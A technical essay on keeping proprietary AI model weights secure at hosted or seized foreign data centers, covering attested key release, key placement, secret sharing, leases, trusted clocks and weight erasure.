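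The manifest is a file that accompanies the model. It identifies the weights and contains the release policy, including the approved image measurements and the hardware evidence an enclave must supply. The company that built the model and the custodian, which runs the key service, both sign it. The builder can also link the manifest to an OpenSSF signature that shows where the weights came from.

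The release follows the same pattern as the other designs. The key service sends a single-use challenge and checks the CPU evidence, and the GPU evidence if the policy requires it. It then encrypts the weight key to a temporary public key tied to the attestation. The enclave must renew its permission at set intervals, or else stop serving and erase the key.

The Agentic AI Foundation article adds that the key service must record in advance which manifest it trusts, because valid signatures alone do not show that a manifest is the right one. If the service accepted whichever manifest an enclave presented, a host could submit an old one whose signatures were still valid but whose approved image had a known flaw.

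The article also describes a small test of the policy check. The software released a placeholder key when Siddique presented the approved measurement. When he presented a different measurement under the same manifest, it withheld the key and reported that the measurement was not on the accepted list. The test used made-up attestations and loaded no weights, so it checked the decision rule but not the hardware protection.

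The public test suite has a similar limit because its 91 tests use made-up root certificates and do not check the cryptographic signatures on GPU evidence. The tests cover the manifest's signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and models derived from the original. Siddique calls the suite a self-test, not independent certification. OPAQUE told Help Net Security that it had also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers, but that claim still needs outside confirmation. The runs described in the article do not include a model spread over several GPUs.

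OPAQUE acknowledges that WCM cannot tell a genuine attestation from one that an attacker signed with a key extracted from a chip. Siddique warns that a Python program can mark a key as erased without proving that the key has left memory. A developer would have to test both the hardware and the erasure on the machines it plans to use.

The two signatures could help if a host state pressured the custodian, because the custodian could not add a new program to the approved list without the builder's signature. However, the custodian also runs the key service, and if it held key B in readable form, it could unwrap A without consulting the manifest. The protection therefore depends on who the custodian is and whether the host can reach it.

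## Choosing where the keys are kept

Key B unwraps the weight key, A, so whoever controls B decides which machines can start the model. A developer can run the key service in its own building, rent one from the cloud provider, or place one inside the hosted data center. It can also let each machine store a sealed copy of A and restart without any service. Keeping keys closer to the machines helps keep the model available when a cable breaks, but it also lets a captor restart the model without the developer's consent.

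### Four placements

The table assumes that the link to the developer is down and that the chips withstand attack. In every case the captor also has the encrypted weights and any enclaves that were already running.

| Placement | Reboot with the link down | What else a captor gains | Who can change the release policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-side key service | The model stays off | Nothing | The developer |
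| Cloud provider's key service | The model starts if the machines can still reach the service | Restarts, and possibly the weights, if it controls the provider | The administrators of the developer's account and, in practice, the provider |
| In-facility broker | The model starts | Restarts at will, and B itself if the broker is an ordinary server | Whoever administers the broker |
| Sealed keys | The model starts | Machines that can restart in any building | Nobody, for keys already sealed |

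If the key service is on the developer's side, the model needs an exchange across the border every time it starts. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires a machine that cannot reach its key service to fail closed, so a machine that restarts while the link is down stays out of use. The developer also takes on difficult engineering. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the developer has to protect the keys, secure a connection over an outside network and validate attestations correctly.

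The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient choice, because some can already check an enclave's attestation before decrypting anything. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker who takes over the administrator account of a developer on AWS could find the encrypted weights in storage, identify the key that protects them and edit the policy to allow decryption. The provider has physical and network access to the same key service. If the provider is also the host, a government that controls it could order it to take the same steps.

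Cloud companies usually run a key service in the same region as the machines that use it. If the international cables were cut, the machines might still be able to use the service while the developer, abroad, couldn't reach it to disable the key.

An in-facility broker also lets the model restart during an outage, as long as the broker and the local network stay up. But a captor who seizes the building also gets the broker. If the broker is an ordinary server, its administrator can copy B from memory or rewrite the release rules.

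Sealed keys need no service. The processor derives an encryption key from a secret inside the chip and the measurement of the approved image. The enclave encrypts A with that derived key and writes the result to disk. After a reboot, the same chip running the same image derives the same key and recovers A. AMD's SEV-SNP lets a confidential virtual machine request such a derived key.

The release policy has no effect on such a restart because no key service checks it. The captor can keep running an image that the developer has retired because of a bug. Installing a new image would change the measurement and make the sealed key unreadable, so the captor has a strong reason not to update.

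### Keeping the key service offline

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline by default and connecting it only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. A developer could start the model at an agreed time, connect the service for half an hour, and then disconnect it. Neither a captor of the data center nor a thief with a stolen password could get a key from the service while it was offline.

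Keeping the key service disconnected between uses works best for a small site. At a site with 100 servers that each restart about once a month, the service would receive about three requests a day. Someone would have to connect it for each request or leave servers idle until the next scheduled session.

Unlike starting a model, renewing a lease doesn't require B. The enclave already holds A, so the developer only has to send it a signed permission. One service can therefore handle renewals all day while another keeps B offline.

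### The conflict over on-premises keys

In NVIDIA's reference flow, the developer loads its keys and release policy into a key management system on the customer's premises. NVIDIA says the developer still "retains exclusive control of model weights". Pattern Labs and Anthropic disagree with that kind of placement. They argue that if only software policies protect a key service, any party other than the developer that holds it could use it to decrypt the weights.

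The disagreement is partly about what control means. In NVIDIA's design, the developer writes the policy and can disable a key. One acceptance test checks that a model fails to start after the developer disables its key. The test assumes that the disable order reaches the key system, but a captor can block the order by cutting the link, which leaves the key enabled.

NVIDIA expects a key vault with hardware protection. The usual device is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that uses keys internally and is built not to export them. An HSM would make B hard to copy, but it would still use B for any request that its policy allowed. After a seizure, the captor might have the administrator's password and use it to change that policy.

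NVIDIA's design for containers doesn't specify where the key broker runs. The operator records in *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* whether it is in the same cluster as the model or outside it. Red Hat, in *Chapter 1. Discover*, tells customers to run Trustee, an open-source service that checks attestations and releases keys, on a separate cluster in a trusted environment. That protects a customer from its cloud provider, but it wouldn't protect a developer from seizure if the separate cluster were in the same building or elsewhere in the host country.

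A developer that rents whole machines and runs its own software on them has more control in peacetime. NVIDIA describes this arrangement for AI companies with dedicated hosts, where the tenant's administrators are trusted but the infrastructure owner is not. But if those administrators work on site, a captor can force them to use their access.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also give a reason to keep keys inside the hosted building. They cite a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues that defines five security levels for model weights. The top two, SL4 and SL5, should withstand attackers from leading cyber-capable institutions up to the most capable nation-states. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic read the report, both levels require the weight encryption key to be generated and stored inside an enclave. They conclude that this effectively means running the key service inside the inference enclave,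 which at a hosted site is in the host's building.

They object to a key service that only software protects. A broker running in an attested enclave would have hardware protection too, so it might satisfy both positions. How well such a broker would hold up in a seizure is worth checking.

### A broker inside an enclave

Before sending B to the broker, the developer would check the broker's attestation, just as a key service checks a model's enclave. The broker's program would accept policy changes only if the developer had signed them. The host then couldn't read B through software or add its own program to the approved list. This answers the objection from Pattern Labs and Anthropic as long as the enclave isn't breached.

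But the captor may not need to read B, because it can start the approved image on an approved machine and request A. The broker will release A because the request meets the policy. Suppose 100 servers crash at random, each about once a month. With a developer-side service and no link, about 63 would have lost the model after a month, whereas a local broker would let all 100 restart. The weights would still be protected from copying, but the captor could run the model for as long as the hardware lasted.

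The developer can limit this by giving the broker's authority an expiry date. The broker would approve restarts during a short outage, then stop until the developer renewed its authority. A captor could also get restarts approved until the authority expired, and the limit would depend on a program and a clock inside the host's building.

The broker must also retain access to its keys after a restart. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, some enclaves based on virtual machines have no persistent storage and no reproducible source of secret random numbers, which makes it hard to build a key service inside them. They suggest an enclave that never shuts down and keeps its keys in encrypted memory, though they acknowledge that this complicates the engineering.

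A broker that keeps B only in memory can survive a cable cut, but it loses B in a full power cut and then has to ask the developer for another copy. This is useful to a developer worried about seizure, because captors who unplugged the machines to carry them away would lose B. But a power failure unrelated to a seizure also stops the service. When firefighters shut off both the mains and the generators at an AWS site in the UAE, such a broker there would have lost its keys. The developer could run several brokers on separate power supplies and let them copy B to one another after attestation, but a captor could keep those running too.

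An enclave broker also concentrates risk, because an attacker who breaks it gets B for the whole site. If the broker runs on the same type of chip as the models, one hardware flaw could expose both. If the captor can forge attestations, it can send them to the local broker as often as it likes without anyone outside noticing.

Alternatively, the developer could run the key service in an enclave in a building it controls outside the host country. Key A would then pass between enclaves in encrypted form, and no person could read either key. This departs from the reading by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, in which the key never leaves the inference enclave, but it keeps the hardware protection that the RAND levels require. This arrangement is better for a site that might be seized because the developer could still refuse a restart.

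### What a verifier needs offline

A broker that works without a link also has to evaluate attestations without one. Besides a program to check signatures, it needs recent copies of the chip makers' reference data and certificates, called collateral, stored at the site.

| Cached collateral | What the verifier learns from it | Risk of an old copy |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's reference manifests | Which GPU firmware and driver versions are known to be good | New versions fail, and a withdrawn one may still pass |
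| NVIDIA's certificate status | Whether the certificates for the GPU and the manifests are still valid | A GPU with a revoked certificate passes |
| The CPU maker's certificates, revocation lists and firmware data | Whether the processor is genuine and its firmware acceptable | A revoked chip or outdated firmware passes |
| The developer's release policy | Which images and chips may receive the key | A retired image passes |

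NVIDIA's license terms define three online services that it runs for its part of the attestation process (NVIDIA, 2026). One publishes the reference manifests, and another reports whether a certificate is valid, revoked or unknown, using a standard method called OCSP. The third, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), compares the attestation evidence with the manifests and returns a signed pass or fail.

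A verifier that relies on NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) fails when NRAS is unavailable. Intel (2026) warns that its attestation service then returns no result for a combined CPU and GPU check. A long delay can also cause the nonce to expire before the check finishes.

NVIDIA and Intel both offer a local verifier that compares the measurements on site, so the site doesn't need to call NRAS for each check. However, the site still depends on outside services. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows the local program calling the manifest and certificate services, and Intel's version also depends on NVIDIA for both kinds of data.

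Trust Outpost is NVIDIA's software for storing the reference manifests and certificate status on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for sites with strict data-sovereignty rules or no outside connection. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. Trust Outpost does not store the weight keys or decide who gets them, so a site that uses it still needs a verifier and a key broker.

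### How a cache can hide a revocation

A host that controls the cache can hide a certificate's revocation from the verifier. Suppose the cache holds a response, signed by NVIDIA on May 9, that a GPU's certificate is good. On May 10, NVIDIA learns that someone has extracted the GPU's attestation key and revokes the certificate. The host can keep serving the May 9 response, and a broker that checks only the signature will accept it because the signature is genuine.

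A nonce would expose the old certificate answer, as it does a replayed attestation. But a cache cannot sign a new answer itself, so a verifier that requires a nonce cannot work offline. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* treats the nonce as optional for certificate queries, and its sample command omits it. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the attestation result records whether the nonce in the certificate answer matched, so a developer-side service with a live connection can require a match.

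An offline verifier has to use an age limit instead. Certificate answers normally carry signed dates, so the verifier can reject those that have expired. If it accepts answers for one day, the site can verify machines for at most a day after the link fails. If it accepts them for 30 days, service can continue for up to a month, but the captor can also use a revoked GPU for that long. NVIDIA's template requires expired collateral to fail closed, so the developer can't let the site run through a longer outage without also letting revoked GPUs go undetected for longer.

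The age limit also depends on a clock that the host can't change. If the broker takes the date from the host's machine, the host can set the clock back so that an old answer still appears current. An enclave can measure how much time has passed since it started, but after a restart it has to get the date from an outside source.

A compromised GPU would keep passing attestation until a verifier received notice that its certificate had been revoked, because the certificate expires too late to help. In a sample attestation result from Intel, the certificate chain for the GPU's report expires at the end of the year 9999, while the chains for the driver and firmware manifests expire in late 2027.

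The developer also has to set an age limit for the reference manifests. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* says that NVIDIA's manifest service doesn't specify how long to store its responses, so each client decides for itself.

NVIDIA's license terms offer some protection against a careless cache operator, because they require a company that caches NVIDIA's data for its customers to publish how often it does so and to pass on news of revocations promptly. A host that has seized the data center would have little reason to obey those terms, so the developer should run the verifier itself wherever the link allows and fetch the collateral directly from the chip makers.

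### Restoring an old sealed key

Deleting a sealed key from a machine's disk does not destroy copies the host made earlier. Suppose the host copies a server's disk on Monday, while the disk holds a sealed copy of key A, and the developer orders the enclave to delete the key on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the host can restore the disk from its copy and restart the approved image. The chip and the measurement have not changed, so the enclave recovers A. This rollback attack does not require breaking the encryption, because every file the host restores was once valid.

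The usual defense is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only increase. The enclave stores the counter's value, say 41, in the sealed file. When it deletes the key, it raises the counter to 42. If the host restores the old file, the enclave finds 41 in the file and 42 in the hardware, and refuses to use the key.

The counter must be stored where the host cannot reset it. Many virtual machines use a simulated security chip, and if the host's software runs the simulation, the host can restore an old copy of the counter along with the disk. A counter in a physical chip is harder to reset, though the enclave must also check that nobody has swapped the chip. The developer could keep the counter on its own server, but then the machine could not restart without a connection to that server, and restarting offline is the main reason for sealing the key.

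Even a sound counter helps only if the deletion order arrives. If a captor cuts the link before the developer sends the order, both numbers stay at 41 and the sealed key stays usable. The developer can write an expiry date into the sealed file, but an expiry date has the same clock problem as the cached certificates.

Sealed keys are therefore the worst of the four placements for a site the host might seize. A developer that uses them should assume the host can restart the model as long as the chips work.

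### Splitting the key

A developer can also divide B into shares, so that no single place holds enough to recover it. In the simplest version, one share is a random 32-byte number and the other is the number that combines with it to produce B. Nobody can learn anything about B from one share alone. If the broker in the facility holds one share and the developer holds the other, a captor that breaks into the broker still cannot unwrap A.

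Secret sharing extends this to larger groups. B can be represented as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Three custodians each receive a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore B, but infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single custodian learns nothing about B. Real systems use whole-number arithmetic instead of a drawn line, and the same method works for other group sizes and thresholds, such as any three custodians out of five.

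The host must have fewer shares within its reach than are needed to release the key. With a two-of-three rule, the developer might give one share to the broker, keep one at home and leave the last with a company in a third country. If a cable to the developer's country failed, the site could still start the model with help from the third country.

Each custodian should check the enclave's attestation and encrypt its share to the enclave's public key. The enclave then combines the shares. If the broker combined them instead, it would hold all of B, so splitting B would not protect it from an attacker who had broken into the broker.

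The split also affects who can block a restart. Under the two-of-three rule, the developer can't do so alone, because the broker and the third-country company together hold enough shares. To keep a veto, the developer has to make its own share compulsory, but then the model can't restart when the developer is unreachable. In a complete blackout, neither arrangement lets the site restart.

### The host's objection

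If the key is held abroad, a foreign company could cut off a hospital or ministry that relies on the model by refusing to authorize a restart, and that company's government could order it to refuse. Western sanctions cut Russian airlines off from aircraft support in 2022, so a host can reasonably expect governments to use such dependence. NVIDIA says that companies want to process data in environments they control and to depend less on metered online services. A model that needs foreign permission at every boot only partly meets the second goal.

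The host can lose service without any political dispute. War has shut down cloud regions in the Gulf and telecom networks in Sudan, and a damaged undersea cable could isolate a site for weeks. A strict developer-side design would then leave working servers idle, perhaps when the country needed them most.

The developer cannot fully answer this objection, because a disconnected machine cannot reliably distinguish a cut cable from a seizure. If the machine may restart without permission for ten days after an accident, anyone who seizes it also gets ten days. The most the two sides can do is agree on how long that period lasts and what happens when it ends.

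The developer and the host can make refusal to release a key less arbitrary. Their contract can list the grounds on which the developer may withhold a key and require notice when giving it is safe. They can also split the key among the developer, the host and a company in a third country, so that any two can release it. This can prevent the developer from shutting the site down alone, if the developer is willing to trust the company to recognize a seizure. For essential services, the host can also keep a model ready whose weights anyone may download (an open-weight model), since no foreign key service can stop it.

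How much delay a developer should accept depends on what the captor could do with the model. If the model could help with serious cyberattacks, a few weeks of lost service is probably the smaller harm. If its abilities are close to those of models anyone can download, the host's need for continuity matters more, and an enclave broker with limited authority is a reasonable compromise.

### Proprietary models at air-gapped sites

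A developer-side service cannot release keys directly to an air-gapped site, which has no connection to outside networks. The public designs therefore move the key system into the building. Fortanix, a security company whose products NVIDIA uses in one reference design, sells an on-premises platform that releases keys only after verifying both CPUs and GPUs (Fortanix 2025). According to its announcement, however, the platform uses the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) for this, and an air-gapped site would have to replace that service with a local verifier and cached collateral.

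NVIDIA's open-source container design, released in May 2026, leaves the key vault to a separate product. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* says the vault must be hardware-backed. The matching configuration template allows a local cache for collateral but also lists outgoing connections to the key broker and the image registry. Those settings are for a site with restricted internet access, so an air-gapped site would need a local replacement for each connection.

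Companies already offer proprietary models that run on customers' premises. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, use enclaves on Blackwell GPUs to protect weights there. It also lists Deepgram, a voice AI company that works with Fortanix at regulated sites. NVIDIA's summary does not explain where the keys are kept, how long a disconnected machine can keep restarting, or how the developer would withdraw a key.

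Once keys are inside an air-gapped building, a developer can withdraw one only by having someone on site carry out the order or by having set a limit on the key before the site went offline. During a seizure, only the limit works. A developer that loads keys without such a limit should assume that the model will be permanently available to whoever holds the building.

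## Setting leases and heartbeats

A developer can use heartbeats and leases to limit how long it trusts a hosted machine. A heartbeat is a signed message that an enclave sends regularly to show that it is still running and still attested. If the heartbeats stop, an outside party stops trusting the machine. A lease is permission to hold the weight key for a set time. If the enclave doesn't renew the lease in time, the approved program inside the enclave erases the key and the weights.

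Leases and heartbeats are easy to confuse because one message can serve as a heartbeat and also renew a lease. Suppose an enclave sends a heartbeat every ten minutes, and each reply extends a one-hour lease. It sends one at 11:55, and at noon the host cuts the cable. By 12:15 two heartbeats have failed to arrive, and the key service refuses to send that enclave any more keys. The model is already running, though, and keeps answering users inside the country. At 12:55 the lease runs out, and the enclave's program erases the weights without any message from outside.

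Only the lease affects a running machine after the link is cut. A developer with heartbeats alone would notice they were missing within minutes but could not stop the model.

### MITRE's continuous attestation draft

MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, and two security companies published a detailed heartbeat design in May 2026, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary attestation checks a machine when it starts and misses a break-in an hour later, so the draft calls for new evidence at regular intervals for as long as the machine runs. Software inside or next to the enclave evaluates the evidence and publishes a verdict of pass, alert or fail.

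Each published verdict is a signed event with a timestamp and a sequence number higher than the previous one. The receiver rejects any event whose number is not higher than the last it received, so a host cannot resend an old passing verdict. The recommended failure window is twice the reporting interval, or 20 minutes for a machine that reports every 10 minutes. A reboot starts a new session with new numbering, and the receiver must stop trusting the old session and require a complete attestation.

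The draft has two rules for a machine that stops reporting. Under the first, the component that publishes the verdicts issues a fail verdict. If that component is also at the hosted site, a host that cuts the connection blocks this verdict too. Under the second, the receiver therefore treats the machine as untrusted if nothing arrives within the window. In a seizure, the developer would rely on the receiver's rule.

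| Part of the draft | Result | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Silence past the window | The receiver stops trusting the machine | Key service and other outside systems |
| Fail verdict | The key service withdraws access to keys | Key service |
| Service credentials that last two to three reporting intervals | Other services stop accepting the machine | Those other services |
| New session after a reboot | The machine must pass a full attestation again | Key service |

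None of these measures erases anything from a running machine's memory. Spina and colleagues write that a workload "effectively becomes inert" after its keys are revoked. This is true of a program that needs the key service each time it opens a file. But an enclave running a model requests key A only once, at startup, and can keep running after the key is revoked, so a developer that adopts the draft still has to add a lease.

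### Offline licensing for AI chips

Researchers proposed a similar time limit for AI chips before anyone applied it to weights. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a signed permission that it can check without a network connection. The signing authority can switch a chip off by not signing the next permission.

CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, outlined a hardened security module for all high-performance data center AI chips. The module could enforce rules of this kind. A few months later, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, argued that chip makers could add a minimal version to existing chips through a firmware update, possibly within a year. The chips would need to verify their firmware, reject older versions of it and have secure permanent memory. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements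 About AI Development* (2025) calls such firmware "very unlikely to be secure against state actors".

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the limit into the chip's circuits instead. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an essential step of the chip's work. A block's allowance starts at zero when the power comes on, rises when the block receives a valid license and falls by one with every operation. At zero, the block stops the step it controls. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that its holder has shielded and disconnected, and the same reasoning applies to a seized server.

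Developers cannot yet order chips built to these designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates hardware off-switches as still needing research and development, although Intel already sells a product that unlocks chip features by license. Current policy focuses on where chips are. The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). In early December 2026, the act was headed into the annual defense bill but was not yet law. NVIDIA has also begun requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Neither measure, as described, makes a chip stop working when a permission expires.

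A chip license is also easier to enforce than a weight lease. In one scheme from the research organization RAND, an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal speed, which makes it useless for training a large model. Slowing a seized server to 1% would still leave all its weights in memory for the captor to attack. The weights therefore have to be erased when the lease ends, and for now the developer has to write the erasure step into its own program.

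### Finding a clock the host cannot change

To enforce a lease, the program needs to know how much time has passed since the last renewal, but not the date. Most processors have a time-stamp counter, a register that increases at a fixed rate, so the program can read it twice and subtract the first reading from the second.

On an ordinary server, the host can falsify that counter. *TriHaRd* (2025) explains that the operating system can write a new value into it and the hypervisor can shift or scale the value each virtual machine reads. If the host halved the counter's rate, a four-hour lease would last eight hours.

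Confidential virtual machines protect the counter better. According to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025), Intel's TDX detects a hypervisor that shifts the counter and returns an error when the virtual machine next tries to run. AMD's SecureTSC feature keeps a protected machine's counter rising steadily even if the hypervisor changes its own. Researchers are still probing both systems for weaknesses. On AMD processors, the approved program should confirm that SecureTSC is on before it asks for the weight key.

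Older enclaves needed makeshift clocks. *SvTPM* (2019) describes one in which a program thread counts in a loop and a timer elsewhere in the processor's chipset regularly corrects the count. Without the corrections, a host could slow the count by giving the enclave less processor time, which would extend the lease.

Asking a time server over the network doesn't solve the problem, because the host carries the messages. Encryption and signatures stop the host from changing a message, but *SoK* (2025) points out that they don't stop it from delaying one. The host could receive a renewal at noon and deliver it at 12:50. If the enclave started a one-hour lease on delivery, the lease would run until 1:50.

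The enclave can prevent this by counting the lease from when it sends the request. If it sends the request at 11:59, a one-hour lease ends at 12:59 no matter when the reply arrives. A slow network then slightly shortens the enclave's usable lease, and a host gains nothing by delaying replies.

A lease can also limit work instead of time. The allowance in Petrie's chip falls with each operation, and a model's program could similarly count the words it has produced. Such an allowance needs no clock, so a host could not extend it by tampering with one, but the host could save the unused part for months. A developer can set both limits and end the lease when either runs out. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes offline licenses that put a budget and an expiry date in the same signed permission.

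### Paused and copied machines

The host controls when a virtual machine gets processor time. Spina and colleagues assume that a hostile host can stop and start virtual machines, and their draft does not protect against denial of service. While a virtual machine is paused, none of its code runs, including the code that would erase the weights.

The time-stamp counter keeps rising during a pause. If the host pauses the machine for a day and then resumes it, the program finds on its next check that a four-hour lease has expired. The developer must make sure the program runs this check before doing any more work with the model.

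The program should check the lease before every batch, in the same thread that sends work to the GPU, so that the host cannot run the model without also running the check. If the check ran in a separate timer thread, the host could block it without stopping the model. A large virtual machine may have 64 virtual processors, and the host could run the ones that produce answers while giving little or no time to the one with the timer.

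This still leaves a serious gap. A captor can pause the machine five minutes after taking the building and leave it paused, with the power on and the weights in GPU memory. The lease then runs out, but no code is running to enforce it. The captor can't use the model while it is paused, but it can take its time physically attacking the chips.

While the link works, the developer can look for suspicious pauses. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes puzzles that a GPU must solve one step at a time, so a late answer suggests an interruption. The paper presents the timing as a rough indicator, not proof. A missed heartbeat gives a similar warning with less overhead, but neither method helps after the host cuts the link.

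A host can save an ordinary virtual machine to a file and later run several copies of it. If this worked on an enclave, the captor could save the machine just after a lease renewal and restore it whenever the lease ran out. Confidential computing blocks the simple version of this attack, because the host would save only ciphertext, and the key that decrypts it is lost when the virtual machine shuts down. SEV-SNP and TDX also prevent the host's software from writing old contents back into a running machine's memory.

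Both systems have an approved way to move a running confidential virtual machine to another server. Cloud companies use such moves for maintenance. A move would carry key A and the rest of the lease to hardware that the developer may not have enrolled, so the release policy should forbid it.

The program should also keep the lease only in memory. If it stored the expiry on disk, the host could restore an older file, as it could with a sealed key. With nothing on disk, a rebooted enclave has no lease and must request the key again. A sealed copy of A would defeat the lease, because the machine could recover the key after a reboot.

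### Binding each renewal to fresh evidence

A renewal should be nearly as strict as the first release of the key. Otherwise, the host could pass attestation once and then keep the lease alive by other means. One exchange could go as follows:

1. The enclave creates a random number, notes the value of its time-stamp counter and asks the key service for a renewal.
2. The service replies with a random number of its own.
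3. The enclave collects new attestations from the CPU and every GPU, bound to both numbers and to its own public key.
4. The service checks the evidence against today's release policy and confirms that nobody has suspended the site.
5. The service signs a permission that contains the enclave's public key, the enclave's random number and the length of the lease.
6. The enclave verifies the signature and sets the expiry by adding the lease length to the time it noted in step 1.

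The service's number is a nonce, as in the first release, and the enclave's number prevents the host from replaying an old permission. Because the permission includes the public key, the host can't use one machine's renewal on another. Checking the current policy lets the developer retire software, since an enclave running a withdrawn image or outdated firmware loses its lease at the next renewal.

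Even a fresh attestation can miss a compromise, because the measurement of the image dates from startup and stays the same if someone later exploits a bug in the running program. Spina and colleagues address this by checking the operating system's memory and the behavior of programs while they run. Such a check can cover gigabytes, so the machine evaluates the results itself and sends out only the signed verdict. The service could refuse to renew the lease after a bad verdict. But an attacker who already controls the program can ignore the lease, so the refusal mainly protects keys that the machine has not yet received.

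The key that signs renewals also needs protection, because anyone who steals it can renew every lease. For chip licenses, Petrie recommends requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips. A developer can adapt the idea of separate keys by using one signing key per site. Requiring several signers is harder, because 100 machines that renew every ten minutes make 14,400 requests a day, far too many for people to approve. Instead, servers in different countries could each sign automatically, and the enclave could require signatures from two of them.

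### What the program must erase

The program has to erase both key A and the decrypted weights from every place where it put them. The model can keep running without the key because the weights are already in memory, and if only the weights are erased, the enclave can decrypt them again from disk.

The program should first stop accepting requests and overwrite A, which takes almost no time for a 32-byte key. Ciphers usually expand a key into a longer working form before using it, and the program must overwrite that too. It then overwrites the weights in each GPU's memory. Copies may also remain in the CPU's memory, where the loader decrypted the weights before sending them to the GPUs. Releasing memory to the operating system usually leaves the old contents in place, so the program must overwrite the memory before releasing it.

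Other leftover data includes the session keys for the links between chips, the model's cache for each conversation, and any crash dumps. The developer can simplify the cleanup by disabling both crash dumps and disk swapping when it builds the image. The program should shut down its virtual machine last, because the hardware then destroys the temporary memory keys.

A GPU that can write three terabytes per second could erase 125 gigabytes in about a twentieth of a second by overwriting them. The erasure may not work, however, if the captor has physical access to the chips.

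When a model is spread over several servers, each enclave needs its own lease. If only the first server erased its share, the others would still hold theirs.

### How long a lease should last

A shorter lease gives a captor less time with the model but makes it more likely that an ordinary network fault will shut the model down.

An enclave holds a lease of length L and renews it at intervals of h. If the host cuts the link just after a renewal, the enclave can run for almost all of L, but if the host cuts it just before the next renewal is due, only L − h remains. With a one-hour lease and renewals every ten minutes, the host gets between 50 and 60 minutes of use.

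An accidental outage stops the model if it lasts longer than the remaining lease. If a site loses its link 12 times a year, for 30 minutes on average, and outage lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which longer outages are steadily rarer, then the share of outages longer than t minutes is e^(−t/30). The expected number of false shutdowns per year is therefore 12 × e^(−t/30), where t is the lease time remaining when the link fails. For a lease of L minutes renewed every h minutes, t is between L − h and L.

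For the one-hour lease, t lies between 50 and 60 minutes. At 60 minutes, the share is e^(−2), or 13.5%, which gives 1.6 shutdowns a year. At 50 minutes, it is 18.9%, which gives 2.3 shutdowns a year.

| Lease, renewed every 10 minutes | Use left after a cut | False shutdowns per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50 to 60 minutes | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| 2 hours | 1 hour 50 minutes to 2 hours | 0.22 to 0.31 |
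| 4 hours | 3 hours 50 minutes to 4 hours | 0.004 to 0.006 |

On these assumptions, a four-hour lease causes a false shutdown about once every 200 years. A longer lease would therefore give a captor more time while barely improving reliability for the host.

The result depends heavily on the average length of an outage. If outages last an hour on average instead of 30 minutes, the four-hour lease causes a false shutdown about once every four or five years, roughly 50 times as often. A developer should measure the outages at its own site before choosing L.

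A backup link can reduce false shutdowns without lengthening the lease. Petrie suggests satellite links or carrying storage devices to the site by hand, with licenses that last for days to leave time to arrange this. Couriers are too slow for a lease of a few hours, but a renewal is a small message that a modest satellite link can carry. If the satellite worked during nine out of ten cable outages, the one-hour lease would cause a false shutdown only once every four to six years, slightly less often than the two-hour lease without a backup. A captor who blocked both links would still have at most an hour before the lease expired.

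If the developer's own service is down for longer than L, every site loses its model, so the renewal servers need to run in several places.

### Why the calculation fails in wartime

The exponential assumption is reasonable for outages caused by router faults but badly wrong for those caused by wars. If outages last 30 minutes on average, it gives a probability of e^(−8,760), effectively zero, that one lasts six months, but the Gulf had a disruption of that length in 2026.

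The AWS sites that Iran damaged in March were still mostly offline more than six months later, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. AWS gave no completion date, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some customers' data cannot be recovered.

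These sites suffered fire, water damage and power cuts as well as lost connections. An enclave there would have lost its weights when the power went off, however long its lease was. The strikes are evidence of how long wartime repairs can take, and a site with power but no network connection could face a similar wait.

A lease that covered such a wait would have to last at least six months, which defeats its purpose because a captor would have the model for that long. A compromise doesn't work either, because a two-week lease would still run out during a long war and would still give a captor the model for two weeks.

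The developer should therefore size the lease for ordinary faults and accept that the model will stop in a war. Users can continue only if they can reach the model elsewhere. Most AWS customers resumed work in other regions from backups or copies of data that was still accessible. Industry insiders told the reporters that the UAE, which usually has strict rules about keeping domestic companies' data in the country, let some organizations move their data abroad during the repairs. A developer and a host could agree on such an exception in advance.

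### The cost of reloading

After a lease expires, the enclave must pass a full attestation, receive A again and decrypt the weights from disk. At two gigabytes per second, a one-terabyte model takes a little over eight minutes to load. If 100 servers share one storage system that delivers 20 gigabytes per second in total, loading all of them takes about 83 minutes.

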